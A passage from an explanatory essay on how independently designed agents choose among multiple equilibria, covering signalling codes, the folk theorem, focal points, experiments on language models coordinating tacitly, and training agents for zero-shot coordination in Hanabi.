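The method is not a rigorous proof, but Berg checked it by listing every equilibrium of random games with 18 options. The number of equilibria rose with the correlation as predicted, although games that small depart noticeably from the formula. The evidence is firmer for pure equilibria. Amiet and colleagues cite a theorem by Rinott and Scarsini showing that the number of pure equilibria goes to zero if the correlation is negative, keeps a Poisson distribution if the correlation is zero, and grows without limit if it is positive.

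Berg also found that as the agents' interests become more aligned, two equilibria picked at random have less in common, so an agent that plays its part in one is less likely to do well with a partner that plays its part in another. Better alignment raises what the agents can gain together, but it also gives them more ways to fail to coordinate.

### Games with a single equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Such a game almost always has exactly one equilibrium. When it has more, each agent's strategy from any one equilibrium is a best reply to the other agent's strategy from any of the rest. Separately built agents therefore can't mismatch the way the two data-exchanging agents do.

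This safety does not extend far beyond zero-sum games, in which the two payoffs in each cell add up to 0. Von Stengel studied the next simplest pattern, in which the payoffs add up to the product of one number for the row and one for the column. He constructed n × n games of this kind with 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, as many as the matching game has.

A game also has a single equilibrium if the agents can find it by repeatedly striking out any option that is worse than another whatever the partner does. The prisoner's dilemma is an example. Few large games have this property. Mimun and colleagues cite a proof that a random two-agent game becomes less likely to have it as the number of options grows.

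A designer can also change the payoffs so that only one equilibrium remains. In *Two-population replicator dynamics and number of Nash equilibria in random matrix games*, Galla subtracts a penalty from each option's payoff in proportion to how often the agent uses that option. In large random games, he finds exponentially many equilibria when the penalty is small and only one when it passes a threshold. The threshold is higher when the agents' payoffs are more similar.

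In the matching game, this penalty can leave a single equilibrium by eliminating every convention. Suppose the payoff from each format falls by 2u times the probability with which the agent uses it. If both agents always use the same format, that format's payoff is 1 − 2u and every other format's is 0. When u is above 1/2, each agent would rather use another format, so no convention survives. In the only remaining equilibrium, both agents choose each of the n formats with equal probability, so with ten formats they match one time in ten.

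Bailey (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games*, proves that almost every game in a broad class of coordination games has a unique equilibrium. The theorem doesn't apply to two agents picking a format, because an agent in his model chooses any list of numbers, positive or negative and of any size, rather than probabilities over a fixed set of options.

### How many codes two agents could share

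Agents that talk need a convention about what their signals mean. In the standard model, which *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* describes, a sender sees which of k states the world is in and sends one of k signals, which have no meaning in advance. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of k acts. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both agents get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

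The agents always succeed if the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver decodes it accordingly. Lewis called this a signalling system, and *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) notes that people now also call it a communication protocol. The sender can assign any of k signals to the first state, any of the remaining k − 1 to the second, and so on, so there are k × (k − 1) × … × 1 = k! codes. For k = 2 there are two, as *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) illustrates. For k = 5 there are 120, and for k = 10 there are 3,628,800.

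Each of these codes is a convention, since either agent would do worse by departing from it alone. If two strangers each pick one of the codes for ten states at random, they have a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of picking the same one. The receiver decodes any given signal correctly with probability 1/10, so the two codes agree on one state on average, and about 37% of the time they agree on none.

Requiring codes to have structure reduces the number of possible codes. Suppose there are nine states, each a combination of one of three colours and one of three shapes, and a signal consists of two symbols, each drawn from the same three. There are 9! = 362,880 codes that give each state its own signal. If one symbol must always stand for colour and the other for shape, the only choices are which position carries the colour (2 ways), which symbol means which colour (6 ways) and which symbol means which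 shape (6 ways). That leaves 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 codes, which is still too many to guess.

The number k! counts only the codes that work perfectly, but agents can also get stuck with a worse one. With three states, the sender might use the same signal for states 1 and 2, while the receiver treats that signal as state 1 and the other two signals as state 3. They succeed in states 1 and 3 and always fail in state 2. The sender can't fix this alone because no signal leads the receiver to the right act for state 2. The receiver can't either, because treating the shared signal as state 2 would make them fail in state 1. *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) cites findings that agents who learn by interacting are not guaranteed to reach a perfect code when there are more than two states.

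### Repeated games and the folk theorem

If the agents in the two-format game meet ten times, any sequence in which they choose the same format as each other in every round is an equilibrium. They could use A every time, B every time, or any mix of the two. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sequences, and the agents don't need threats to sustain any of them, because neither agent gains by deviating in any single round.

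If the game has no known last round, the agents can also use threats, and the number of possible conventions becomes infinite. The folk theorem describes them. Let vᵢ be the lowest expected payoff to which the others can hold agent i when it responds as well as it can. Suppose the agents observe each other's actions and care enough about the future. Then for any average payoffs they could reach by some pattern of play, some equilibrium of the repeated game gives them those payoffs, provided that each agent i gets more than vᵢ.

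In the two-format game these minimums are the mixed-equilibrium payoffs, 4/3 and 2/3, because each agent can hold the other to its minimum by playing its own part in that equilibrium. The average payoffs they could reach form a triangle with corners at (0, 0) for a mismatch, (4, 1) for both using A and (2, 2) for both using B. The folk theorem covers every point of this triangle that gives the first agent more than 4/3 and the second more than 2/3. In the drawing, a # marks payoffs that an equilibrium can sustain, and a dot marks payoffs that the agents could reach but that the theorem doesn't cover.

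```
Second agent's average payoff

  2  |                  #
 5/3 |               #  #  #  #
 4/3 |            .  #  #  #  #  #  #
  1  |         .  .  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
 2/3 |      .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 1/3 |   .  .  .  .
  0  |.
      0        1        2        3        4
             First agent's average payoff
```

The region has five corners, at (4/3, 2/3), (4/3, 4/3), (2, 2), (4, 1) and (8/3, 2/3), and fills 19/27 of the triangle, or about 70%. Alternating between A and B gives the point (3, 1.5), on the region's upper edge. Equilibria can also sustain points below that edge, which are wasteful.

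The proof works by threatened punishment. Take the point (2, 1), which is worse for both agents than alternating.

1. The agents need a pattern with the right average. They can both use A in one round, both use B in the next, and mismatch in the third, with the first agent using A and the second B. Then they start again. The first agent averages (4 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2 and the second averages (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.
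2. Each agent follows the pattern for as long as the other does. If either departs from it, both switch for good to the probabilities that hold the other to its minimum.
3. An agent could gain only in the third round, by matching its partner. Suppose each agent values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now. If the first agent switches to B in the third round, it gets 2 at once and 4/3 in every later round, which is worth 2 + 12 = 14 in total. If it keeps to the pattern, it gets 0, then 4, then 2, and so on, which is worth about 19.3. For the second agent the totals are 7 and about 9.3. Both keep to the pattern.
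4. The threat has to be credible. Here it is, because the two punishing strategies together are the mixed equilibrium of the single round, so neither agent gains by giving up the punishment alone.

Agents that care less about the future won't keep to this pattern. If each valued the next round half as much as the present one, the first agent would get about 3.3 by departing and about 2.9 by conforming. In other games, punishing can also hurt the punisher, so proofs of the folk theorem for those games need more elaborate threats. Real agents may also be unable to observe departures or carry out threats.

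Repetition also gives several equilibria to games that have only one when played once. In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner can keep the other from getting more than −8 per round by confessing. If they are patient, both staying silent in every round, for −2 each, becomes an equilibrium. So does a pattern in which both stay silent in odd rounds and only the first confesses in even rounds. The first then averages −1.5 and the second −6, which is still better for the second than −8. The prisoners still have to choose which kind of cooperation to follow. Clifton's two fair ways of playing repeated Chicken are likewise two points in a region of equilibrium payoffs.

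### When relabelled conventions count as one

Renaming the signals in any of the k! signalling codes produces another that works just as well. A mathematician might therefore say that there is only one code, up to relabelling.

More exactly, two conventions are equivalent if renaming the options can turn one into the other without changing any payoff in the game. The matching game's n conventions then count as one, and its 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria fall into n classes, one for each number of formats that the agents randomise over. But in the two-format game, swapping the names A and B would change the payoffs, so both using A and both using B count as two conventions either way. The same is true of joining and working alone in the stag hunt.

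Counting classes is right for studying what a convention can achieve. A researcher who wants to know whether two agents have learned to communicate perfectly doesn't need to know which of the 3,628,800 codes they use. Counting classes also works for a designer who builds both agents, or who can put a translator between them, because any code will then work. Analysis takes less work too, because whatever is true of one member of a class is true of the rest.

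Equivalence between codes doesn't help two strangers coordinate. Each has to use a particular code, and if they pick different ones from the same class, they fail just as they would with unrelated codes. Equivalence makes their position worse, because the payoffs give no reason to prefer one convention over another. In the stag hunt, by contrast, an agent can at least reason that both would be better off joining. An agent that relies only on payoffs has to treat the n formats of the matching game alike, so it chooses at random and matches with probability 1/n. Some training methods use a game's symmetries to keep agents from settling on such arbitrary choices.

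The strangers need little information to share a code. Specifying one of the 3,628,800 ways to match ten signals to ten states takes 22 bits, less than three typed characters usually take up. Someone who watched the sender use nine of the ten signals, and saw the state each time, would know the whole code. But a message specifying the code has to be written in a code both agents already understand, and learning by watching requires earlier encounters, or at least the freedom to fail in the first few.

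### Finding an equilibrium, the best one, and their number

A program can easily find the pure equilibria in a payoff table by checking every cell. For two agents with 1,000 options each, the table has a million cells. Checking becomes harder with more agents, because even thirty agents with two options each produce a table of more than a billion cells.

Mixed equilibria are harder to find. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium, but finding one is PPAD-complete even for two agents, as Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game*. Every problem in the class PPAD has a solution, but it lies at the end of a path that may be exponentially long. No known method solves all of these problems in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The difficulty remains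 even if every payoff is 0 or 1. Fast methods do exist for zero-sum games and for the slightly broader class that von Stengel studied.

The standard method for two agents, the Lemke-Howson algorithm, follows such a path from corner to corner of the solids described earlier. It takes exponentially many steps on some games, but random games may be easier. Collevecchio and colleagues study games in which each payoff is 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, and give a procedure that finds an equilibrium in polynomial time on average for nearly all choices of that probability. It looks for pure equilibria first, then for mixed ones that use few options, and runs Lemke-Howson only if both searches fail.

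Finding the best equilibrium is harder still. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that deciding whether a two-agent game has an equilibrium with a total payoff above a given figure is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An arbitrary equilibrium is a poor substitute, because in Berg's random games almost all equilibria have about the same payoff and much better ones are exponentially rare. Gilboa and Zemel also found that the best correlated equilibrium is easy to compute, so a designer who can provide the shared signal it needs avoids the difficulty.

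Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that counting the equilibria of a game is also intractable in general. Listing them can take exponential time because there may be exponentially many. The matching game with 50 formats has about 10¹⁵ equilibria, although the formula gives their number at once. Berg had to stop at 18 options because each added option multiplies the work by about 2.6. Listing is feasible if one agent has only a few options. Ickstadt and colleagues compare two methods for games in which one agent has d options and the other has n. Testing combinations of options takes on the order of nᵈ steps, while visiting the corners of the smaller solid takes on the order of n to the power of d/2, with the exponent rounded down. With d = 4 and n = 100, the first method takes on the order of 100 million steps and the second 10,000.

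Agents with common interests can usually compute an equilibrium without difficulty. If they take turns choosing the best reply to each other, every change raises the payoff they share, so they must eventually stop at a pure equilibrium. Mimun and colleagues show that in large random games, even a small share of cells with identical payoffs makes this procedure almost certain to succeed, whereas with fully independent payoffs it almost always fails. But the equilibrium it reaches depends on where it starts. The same is true of the Lemke-Howson algorithm, which begins by selecting one option. In the matching game, it returns the equilibrium in which both agents use the format it began with. Two developers who run the same correct program from different starting formats will therefore build agents that never match.

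## Choosing a convention without communicating

A designer whose agent can't talk to its partner will probably look first at the payoff table, because both agents can read it. The two best-known rules for choosing an equilibrium from payoffs alone are payoff dominance and risk dominance. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out both in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988).

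### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if no agent does worse in it and at least one does better. In the stag hunt, each agent gets 4 if both join and 3 if it works alone, so an agent that follows the rule of choosing the payoff-dominant equilibrium joins. The rule also works in the random common-interest games described earlier, because two agents that both aim for the best cell will reach it.

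Risk dominance depends on how much each agent would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. With two agents and two options, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two agents' losses is larger.

| Convention | First agent's loss from leaving alone | Second agent's loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, both join | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt, both work alone | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 9 |
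| Two-format game, both use A | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 4 |
| Two-format game, both use B | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 4 |

In the stag hunt, working alone is risk dominant, so the two rules lead to opposite choices. An agent should join only if it is more than 75% confident that its partner will join too. If it thinks its partner is equally likely to join or work alone, it should work alone, for an expected payoff of 3 instead of 2. Risk dominance also predicts which convention many groups of learning agents settle on in the long run.

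In the two-format game, neither rule gives an answer. The first company prefers A and the second prefers B, so neither equilibrium payoff dominates the other, and the products of the losses are both 4. A small change in the payoffs would break the tie, but this is little use to strangers, who may estimate the payoffs differently. If one agent estimates the second company's payoff from A at 1.05 and the other at 0.95, their products for A are 4.2 and 3.8, while the product for B is still 4. Agents that both follow risk dominance will then choose different formats.

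### Harsanyi and Selten's general theory

Harsanyi and Selten wanted a procedure that would select exactly one equilibrium in every finite game. In the 1988 version of their procedure, payoff dominance takes priority over risk dominance. To compare the risks of two equilibria in larger games, they give each agent a first estimate of what its partner will do and then adjust the agents' plans until the plans are consistent.

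The stag hunt shows how this works if we leave payoff dominance aside.

1. The first agent doesn't know how confident its partner is that it will join. It treats every level of confidence from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
2. The partner would join only if its confidence was above 3/4. The first agent therefore estimates that the partner will join with probability 1/4.
3. Given that estimate, joining pays 4 × 1/4 = 1 and working alone pays 3, so the first agent works alone. The partner reasons in the same way and also works alone. These choices form an equilibrium, so the procedure stops.

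If the best replies in step 3 did not form an equilibrium, each agent would gradually give less weight to its first estimate and more to its partner's current plan, until the plans did form one. Harsanyi and Selten call this the tracing procedure.

In the two-format game, the same calculation gives a probability of 2/3 that the first agent uses A and 1/3 that the second does, the same as in the wasteful mixed equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten can't avoid this result, because they require that the solution not depend on the names of the agents or options, or on the units in which each agent's payoffs are measured. If we halve the first company's payoffs, both using A gives payoffs of (2, 1) and both using B gives (1, 2). Swapping both the companies and the formats then leaves the game unchanged, so a procedure that ignores names can't select either format. For the same reason, it can't select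 one of the formats in the matching game.

Even where the theory selects a good equilibrium, an agent benefits from following it only if its partner does too. Harsanyi changed the theory in 1995 and made risk dominance the deciding criterion. If one developer builds an agent on the 1988 version and another builds one on the 1995 version, the first agent joins the project in the stag hunt and gets 0, while the second works alone and gets 3. A theory of equilibrium selection is therefore something like a convention among designers, because each does well to use it if the others do, but they could all have used another.

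### Groups that slide to the worst equilibrium

People don't reliably follow payoff dominance, even when everyone ranks the equilibria the same way. The best-known evidence is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose a number from 1 to 7 and was paid 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number.

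If everyone chooses 7, each person earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Any number that everyone chooses is an equilibrium, because someone who goes one higher alone loses 10 cents, and someone who goes one lower alone saves 10 cents but loses 20. The equilibrium at 7 pays everyone the most. Yet only 31% of people chose 7 in the first round, and by the tenth round 72% were choosing 1.

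Choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else does the same, but only 10 cents if anyone chooses 1. Between these two options, a person should choose 7 only if there is more than a 50% chance that all the others will. In a group of fifteen, if people choose independently, each of the fourteen others must be about 95% likely to choose 7. With a single partner, the threshold is 50%, and most people who played repeatedly with the same partner reached 7.

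*Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) points out that the people in these experiments knew the game, so they were uncertain only about each other's choices. His earlier paper, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991), argued that this uncertainty drove the results and that the traditional ways of narrowing down equilibria do not explain them. The arithmetic matters to designers because an agent that sensibly joins a project with one stranger may be wrong to join the same project with fourteen.

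In the games studied in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991), people's pay depended on the median choice in the group instead of the lowest, so one cautious person could not pull the group's choices down. Groups generally stayed at their first-round median instead of sliding downwards, even if another median would have paid everyone more.

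### Focal points

When payoffs don't determine which option to choose, people often rely on something else. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The station stands out, and people expect it to stand out to others, even though it is no better a meeting place than a library. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

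Focal points can work even when they favour one side. In one of Schelling's games, players A and B each named heads or tails and won money only if they named the same one. Heads gave A the larger share and tails gave it to B. Schelling found that 16 of 22 A players and 15 of 22 B players chose heads. If we pair these answers at random, they match 58% of the time, whereas they would never match if each player chose the side that favoured them. In a similar game for three players, A, B and C, everyone had to write the three letters in the same order, and the player whose letter came first won the most. Nine of 12 A players, 10 of 12 B players and 14 of 16 C players wrote ABC, although it put C last. Three players drawn at random from these groups would all write ABC 55% of the time. If they chose among the six orders at random, they would agree one time in 36.

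Schelling's experiments were informal, but Mehta, Starmer and Sugden ran controlled ones in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). They asked one group of students to name something, and paid another group for naming the same thing as an unknown partner. When asked for any positive number, the first group most often chose 7 (11%) and the second most often chose 1 (40%). When asked for a boy's name, 9% of the first group and 50% of the second chose John. When asked for a date, 6% of the first group and 44% of the second chose Christmas Day. Every matching answer paid the same, so the paid students were coordinating through the labels alone.

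Two software agents can do the same if they share labels. In the two-format game, both could choose A by following the rule "use the format whose name comes first in the alphabet". This would fail if each company internally called its own preferred format A, or if one agent followed the alphabet and the other chose the newest format.

### Why do focal points work?

In the level-k account, level-0 agents don't think about their partner and either choose at random or pick whatever catches their attention. A level-1 agent gives the best reply to a level-0 partner, a level-2 agent to a level-1 partner, and so on. In a variant called cognitive hierarchy theory, each agent expects a mixture of all the levels below its own. If level-0 agents lean even slightly toward one option, agents at every higher level choose it, which can produce almost complete agreement.

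When interests conflict, the same reasoning can make coordination worse than chance. Suppose level-0 agents in the two-format game choose at random.

| Level | First agent uses | Second agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, since 4 × ½ is more than 2 × ½ | B, since 2 × ½ is more than 1 × ½ |
| 2 | B, expecting a partner that uses B | A, expecting a partner that uses A |
| 3 | A, expecting a partner that uses A | B, expecting a partner that uses B |

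Two agents at the same level never match. In an experiment by Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich (2008), payoff differences as small as 2% reduced coordination below what random choice would have produced. They proposed that people use labels only to choose between options with equal payoffs. Later experiments with three options instead of two suggest that this proposal is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with Schelling's B players who chose heads. But it is well established that people coordinate less on labels when their interests conflict, which is a reason not to rely on the alphabet in the two-format game.

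The other main account is team reasoning. Each agent works out which rule would serve both of them best if both followed it, then follows that rule, rather than responding to its partner's likely choice. In the stag hunt, the best rule for the pair is to join. Suppose two people must pick the same square from three blue squares and one red one. They match every time if both follow the rule "pick the red one", but only one time in three if both follow "pick a blue one", so a team reasoner picks red, whatever colour people like. This account also fits the students who moved from 7 to 1 when they had to match. A level-1 agent that expected its partner just to name a number would have said 7. But a team reasoner has to assume that its partner also reasons as a member of the team. An agent that joins the project because joining is best for the pair gets 0 if its partner considers only what is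 best for itself.

Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta and colleagues (2010) compared the accounts by giving people the same lists of options with different instructions. Some picked an option freely, some guessed what another participant would choose, and some tried to coordinate. Level-k reasoning predicts that guessers and coordinators will do about the same thing, while team reasoning allows coordinators to do better. The measure was the coordination index, the probability that two participants drawn at random chose the same option. If mⱼ of n participants choose option j, the index is

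CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The index is the probability that two people picked at random chose the same option. Multiplying it by the number of options gives a normalised index, which is about 1 when people choose at random. For example, if 40 of 50 people choose one of five options and the other 10 all choose another, the index is (40 × 39 + 10 × 9)/(50 × 49) = 0.67, and the normalised index is 3.4 out of a possible 5.

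In Amsterdam, coordinators averaged 1.85 on the normalised index and guessers 1.27, which fits team reasoning. In Nottingham, the averages were much closer, at 2.18 and 1.98, which fits the level-k account better. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that how people reason depends on the context. A designer who wants to copy human reasoning may therefore have no single method to copy.

To apply either account, a researcher also needs to know which options stand out. In six experiments, Wolff (2017) asked people which options stood out in the settings of a hide-and-seek game that researchers had explained with level-k reasoning. He concluded that what participants will find salient is not obvious in advance. A researcher who is free to choose what attracts the level-0 agents can fit a level-k model to the data after the fact.

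One response is to get that knowledge from a language model. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o instructions that described different depths of strategic reasoning, and chose the mixture of instructions that best fitted existing data from one simple game. They then drew 1,500 new games at random from a set of 883,320 and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the simulated players gave 1.48 times as much probability to people's actual choices as a standard cognitive hierarchy model did, and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium did. A designer could use such simulations to anticipate human partners, but they do not show how an agent from another company will choose.

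### Language models as players

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models coordinate on focal points. The study covered more than 20 models, and its main analysis used seven whose written reasoning the researchers could read: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. These seven are older or smaller than the most capable systems of late 2026. The models answered the 14 Amsterdam and 14 Nottingham questions under the same three instructions as people. Each model received each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

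The table gives average normalised scores. Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers within each model family, so the scores measure how well models from one family agree with each other. The last two columns are for a prompt about culture, described below.

| Task | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
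| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The models' largest advantage over people is on the picking task, where nobody is trying to coordinate. People's choices vary because their tastes differ, whereas models from one family tend to choose the same thing. Telling people to coordinate raised their scores by 65% in Amsterdam and 82% in Nottingham, but the same instruction raised the models' scores by only about 10%. This suggests that the models agree mostly because they have similar habits, and that they make little use of knowing they have a partner.

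Similar habits help less when the models come from different developers. When all seven models were pooled, they remained competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people in Nottingham clearly beat them at both guessing and coordinating. The evidence for single model families is inconsistent. Aharon and colleagues write that people still outperform them on those two Nottingham tasks, but their table shows the Llama models slightly ahead on guessing and further ahead on coordinating.

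On the questions where the models did badly, they often missed the answer most people chose. When the options were five times of the week, people who wanted to coordinate overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Given four kinds of prize and "win nothing", people chose money and scored 4.33, while the models often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most people who were guessing said 2000, but many models said 1979 because it is the only prime number. 1979 could be a focal point for agents that all noticed this, but few people would notice it.

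### More reasoning and a prompt about culture

Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning settings. More reasoning did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long argument that ended in an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in the list, which is useless when the partner sees the options in a different order. In some cases, reasoning led the model away from the obvious answer. After a prompt about Nottingham, it often chose 1978 because the local football club won the league that year, although 2000 was the more natural choice.

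This fits how focal points work. In the matching game, the payoffs give an agent no reason to prefer one format over another, however long it reasons about them. More reasoning can also lead the agent to find more rules for singling out an option, and its partner may be using a different one.

Aharon and colleagues then tried a prompt that told the models to prefer an option entirely different from the rest, and another that listed four ways for an option to stand out, such as being the only one with some property or lying at the centre of a range. Neither helped much overall. But when they told the models that they and their partner came from Nottingham, and should choose what people from there would like, the models scored as well as people or better. On the question about times of the week, the models given this prompt chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74 for coordination.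 The Nottingham prompt did not help on every question. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, but the models tended to choose whichever came first. Telling them to look for the odd one out made them choose Ontario, the only one outside the United States.

The original instructions said that the partner was another language model, while the culture prompt said that it was a person from Nottingham. Some of the improvement may come from making the partner a person rather than from naming a place, since a model has little information for guessing what an unspecified model will do.

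A high score also doesn't mean that models can coordinate with people. If 25 people all chose Florida and 25 models all chose Ontario, the mixed group would have a normalised score of 2.45, well above chance, even though no person matched a model. Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from GPT-oss-120B with human ones. On the coordination task with the original prompt, the mixed group scored lower than people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The culture prompt reduced these losses to 0.09 and 0.49.

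The study also includes a game in which the players' interests conflict. Two players on a 9 × 9 board each assign several discs to one player or the other. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. Otherwise, both lose 20% of its value. Every way of dividing the discs is an equilibrium, so five discs give 2⁵ = 32 equilibria. The natural focal point is to give each disc to the nearer player. *Focal points in pure coordination games* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) had already reported that distance helped people coordinate in an experiment with discs and squares. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a program that always follows this rule. When it played against recorded human choices, the two sides earned about 61 points in total, compared with 51 for two people and −42 for two players who each claimed everything. Larger models did better in this game, but more reasoning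 again made little difference.

In a final test, models used maps to predict where searchers had found missing hikers in 65 real cases. The best prompt about landmarks and human movement reduced the average error by only 11 metres overall, but by 170 metres, from 2,580 to 2,410, in cases where the hiker was found near a prominent feature. The larger improvement would be hard to exploit in a real search, because another model had identified those cases using the location where each hiker was found. The test also measures prediction more than coordination, since a lost hiker may not be trying to choose the same place as the searchers.

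Agents in these experiments get ready-made names from a language they share. Choosing a signalling code with an unfamiliar partner is harder because the signals have no meanings to begin with.

### Using past play to create labels

Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller's *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990) showed how agents with no shared labels can coordinate if they meet repeatedly. Suppose two agents can choose among ten formats, and each agent's company lists the formats in its own order under its own names. After each round, each agent can see which format the other used. Both gain if they choose the same format, whichever it is.

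In the first round the agents have no way to tell the formats apart, so each chooses at random, and they match with probability 1/10. If they don't match, both can now distinguish two of the ten formats from the rest, because each agent has used one of them. They can then proceed as follows.

1. Each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to repeat its own format or switch to the one its partner used.
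2. If exactly one of them switches, they match. This happens with probability 1/2.
3. If both repeat or both switch, they fail again, but the same two formats are still in use, so they toss again.
4. Once they match, both keep using the format that worked.

If the two agents don't match in the first round, they need two more rounds on average. The expected total is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 rounds, compared with 10 if they keep choosing at random among all ten formats. The chance that they still haven't matched after five rounds is 0.9 × (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, compared with 59% if they keep choosing among all ten.

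| Number of formats | Average rounds, using the two already tried | Average rounds, choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.998 | 1,000 |

However many formats there are, the average stays below three rounds. With exactly three formats, the agents can do better. After a first mismatch, both can choose the one format that neither has used, so they are certain to match in the second round. The average is then 1 + 2/3, or about 1.7 rounds. If the agents already have different roles that both recognise, they don't need the coin either, because they can follow the rule "use the format that the opener of the connection used last time" and match in the second round.

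The procedure depends on the agents not caring which option they match on. After a mismatch in the two-format game, the agents face the same choice again because they have already used both available formats. If the first agent used A and the second used B, each would rather repeat its own choice and have the other switch, and neither has a reason to toss a fair coin.

The agents must also follow the same procedure. Suppose one tosses a coin between the two formats already used, while the other tries one of the eight unused formats each time. Both procedures are sensible ways to use past play, but the agents can't match for as long as both keep following them.

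## Training agents to coordinate with strangers

The rules described so far are short enough for a designer to write by hand. For more complicated tasks, developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and shifts towards those that lead to higher scores. Training produces a policy, which maps everything the agent has observed so far to its next action. However, an agent can learn to coordinate perfectly with its training partner but be unable to coordinate with any other agent.

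Developers detect this problem by comparing agents' scores in self-play with their scores in cross-play, usually with agents from separate runs of the same training method. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked which general training method several designers should choose if they can agree on nothing else and their agents must work together in games nobody can foresee. Zero-shot coordination means succeeding at the first meeting under these conditions. The research assumes that all agents receive the same score, so the same outcome is best for all of them.

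### Private codes in Hanabi

Most of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players build one stack per colour in ascending order and score a point for each card they place, so the maximum score is 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a token from a small shared supply to give a hint. A hint identifies every card of a chosen colour or number in a partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives each time someone plays a card out of order, and usually scores zero if it loses all three.

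Because hints are scarce, agents benefit from making them convey more than their literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play the first card from the left. Training could produce such a code from a chance habit. Suppose one agent happens to hint blue slightly more often when its partner's first card is playable. The partner then scores slightly more by playing that card after the hint, so training strengthens this response. That makes the hint more useful, so the first agent learns to give it more often in that situation. If the agent had happened to favor red, training would have produced a code based on red with the same self-play score.

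Hu and colleagues measured how much agents' scores fall when they play with unfamiliar partners. They used twelve agents trained by one method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), with four network designs and three random starting points for each. They paired every agent with itself and with every other agent, and put the average scores in a 12 × 12 table. The 12 self-play cells averaged 23.97 points and the 132 cross-play cells averaged 2.52. In one cross-play pairing, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

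### Reading a cross-play table

The pattern is easier to see in a smaller game. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, introduced one that later work calls Cat and Dog. Alice sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. Alice has these options:

- She can bail out, which ends the game and earns the pair 1.
- She can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which costs the pair 5.
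- She can switch on a lamp that Bob sees, or leave it off, at no cost.

Bob then guesses, for 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 0.5.

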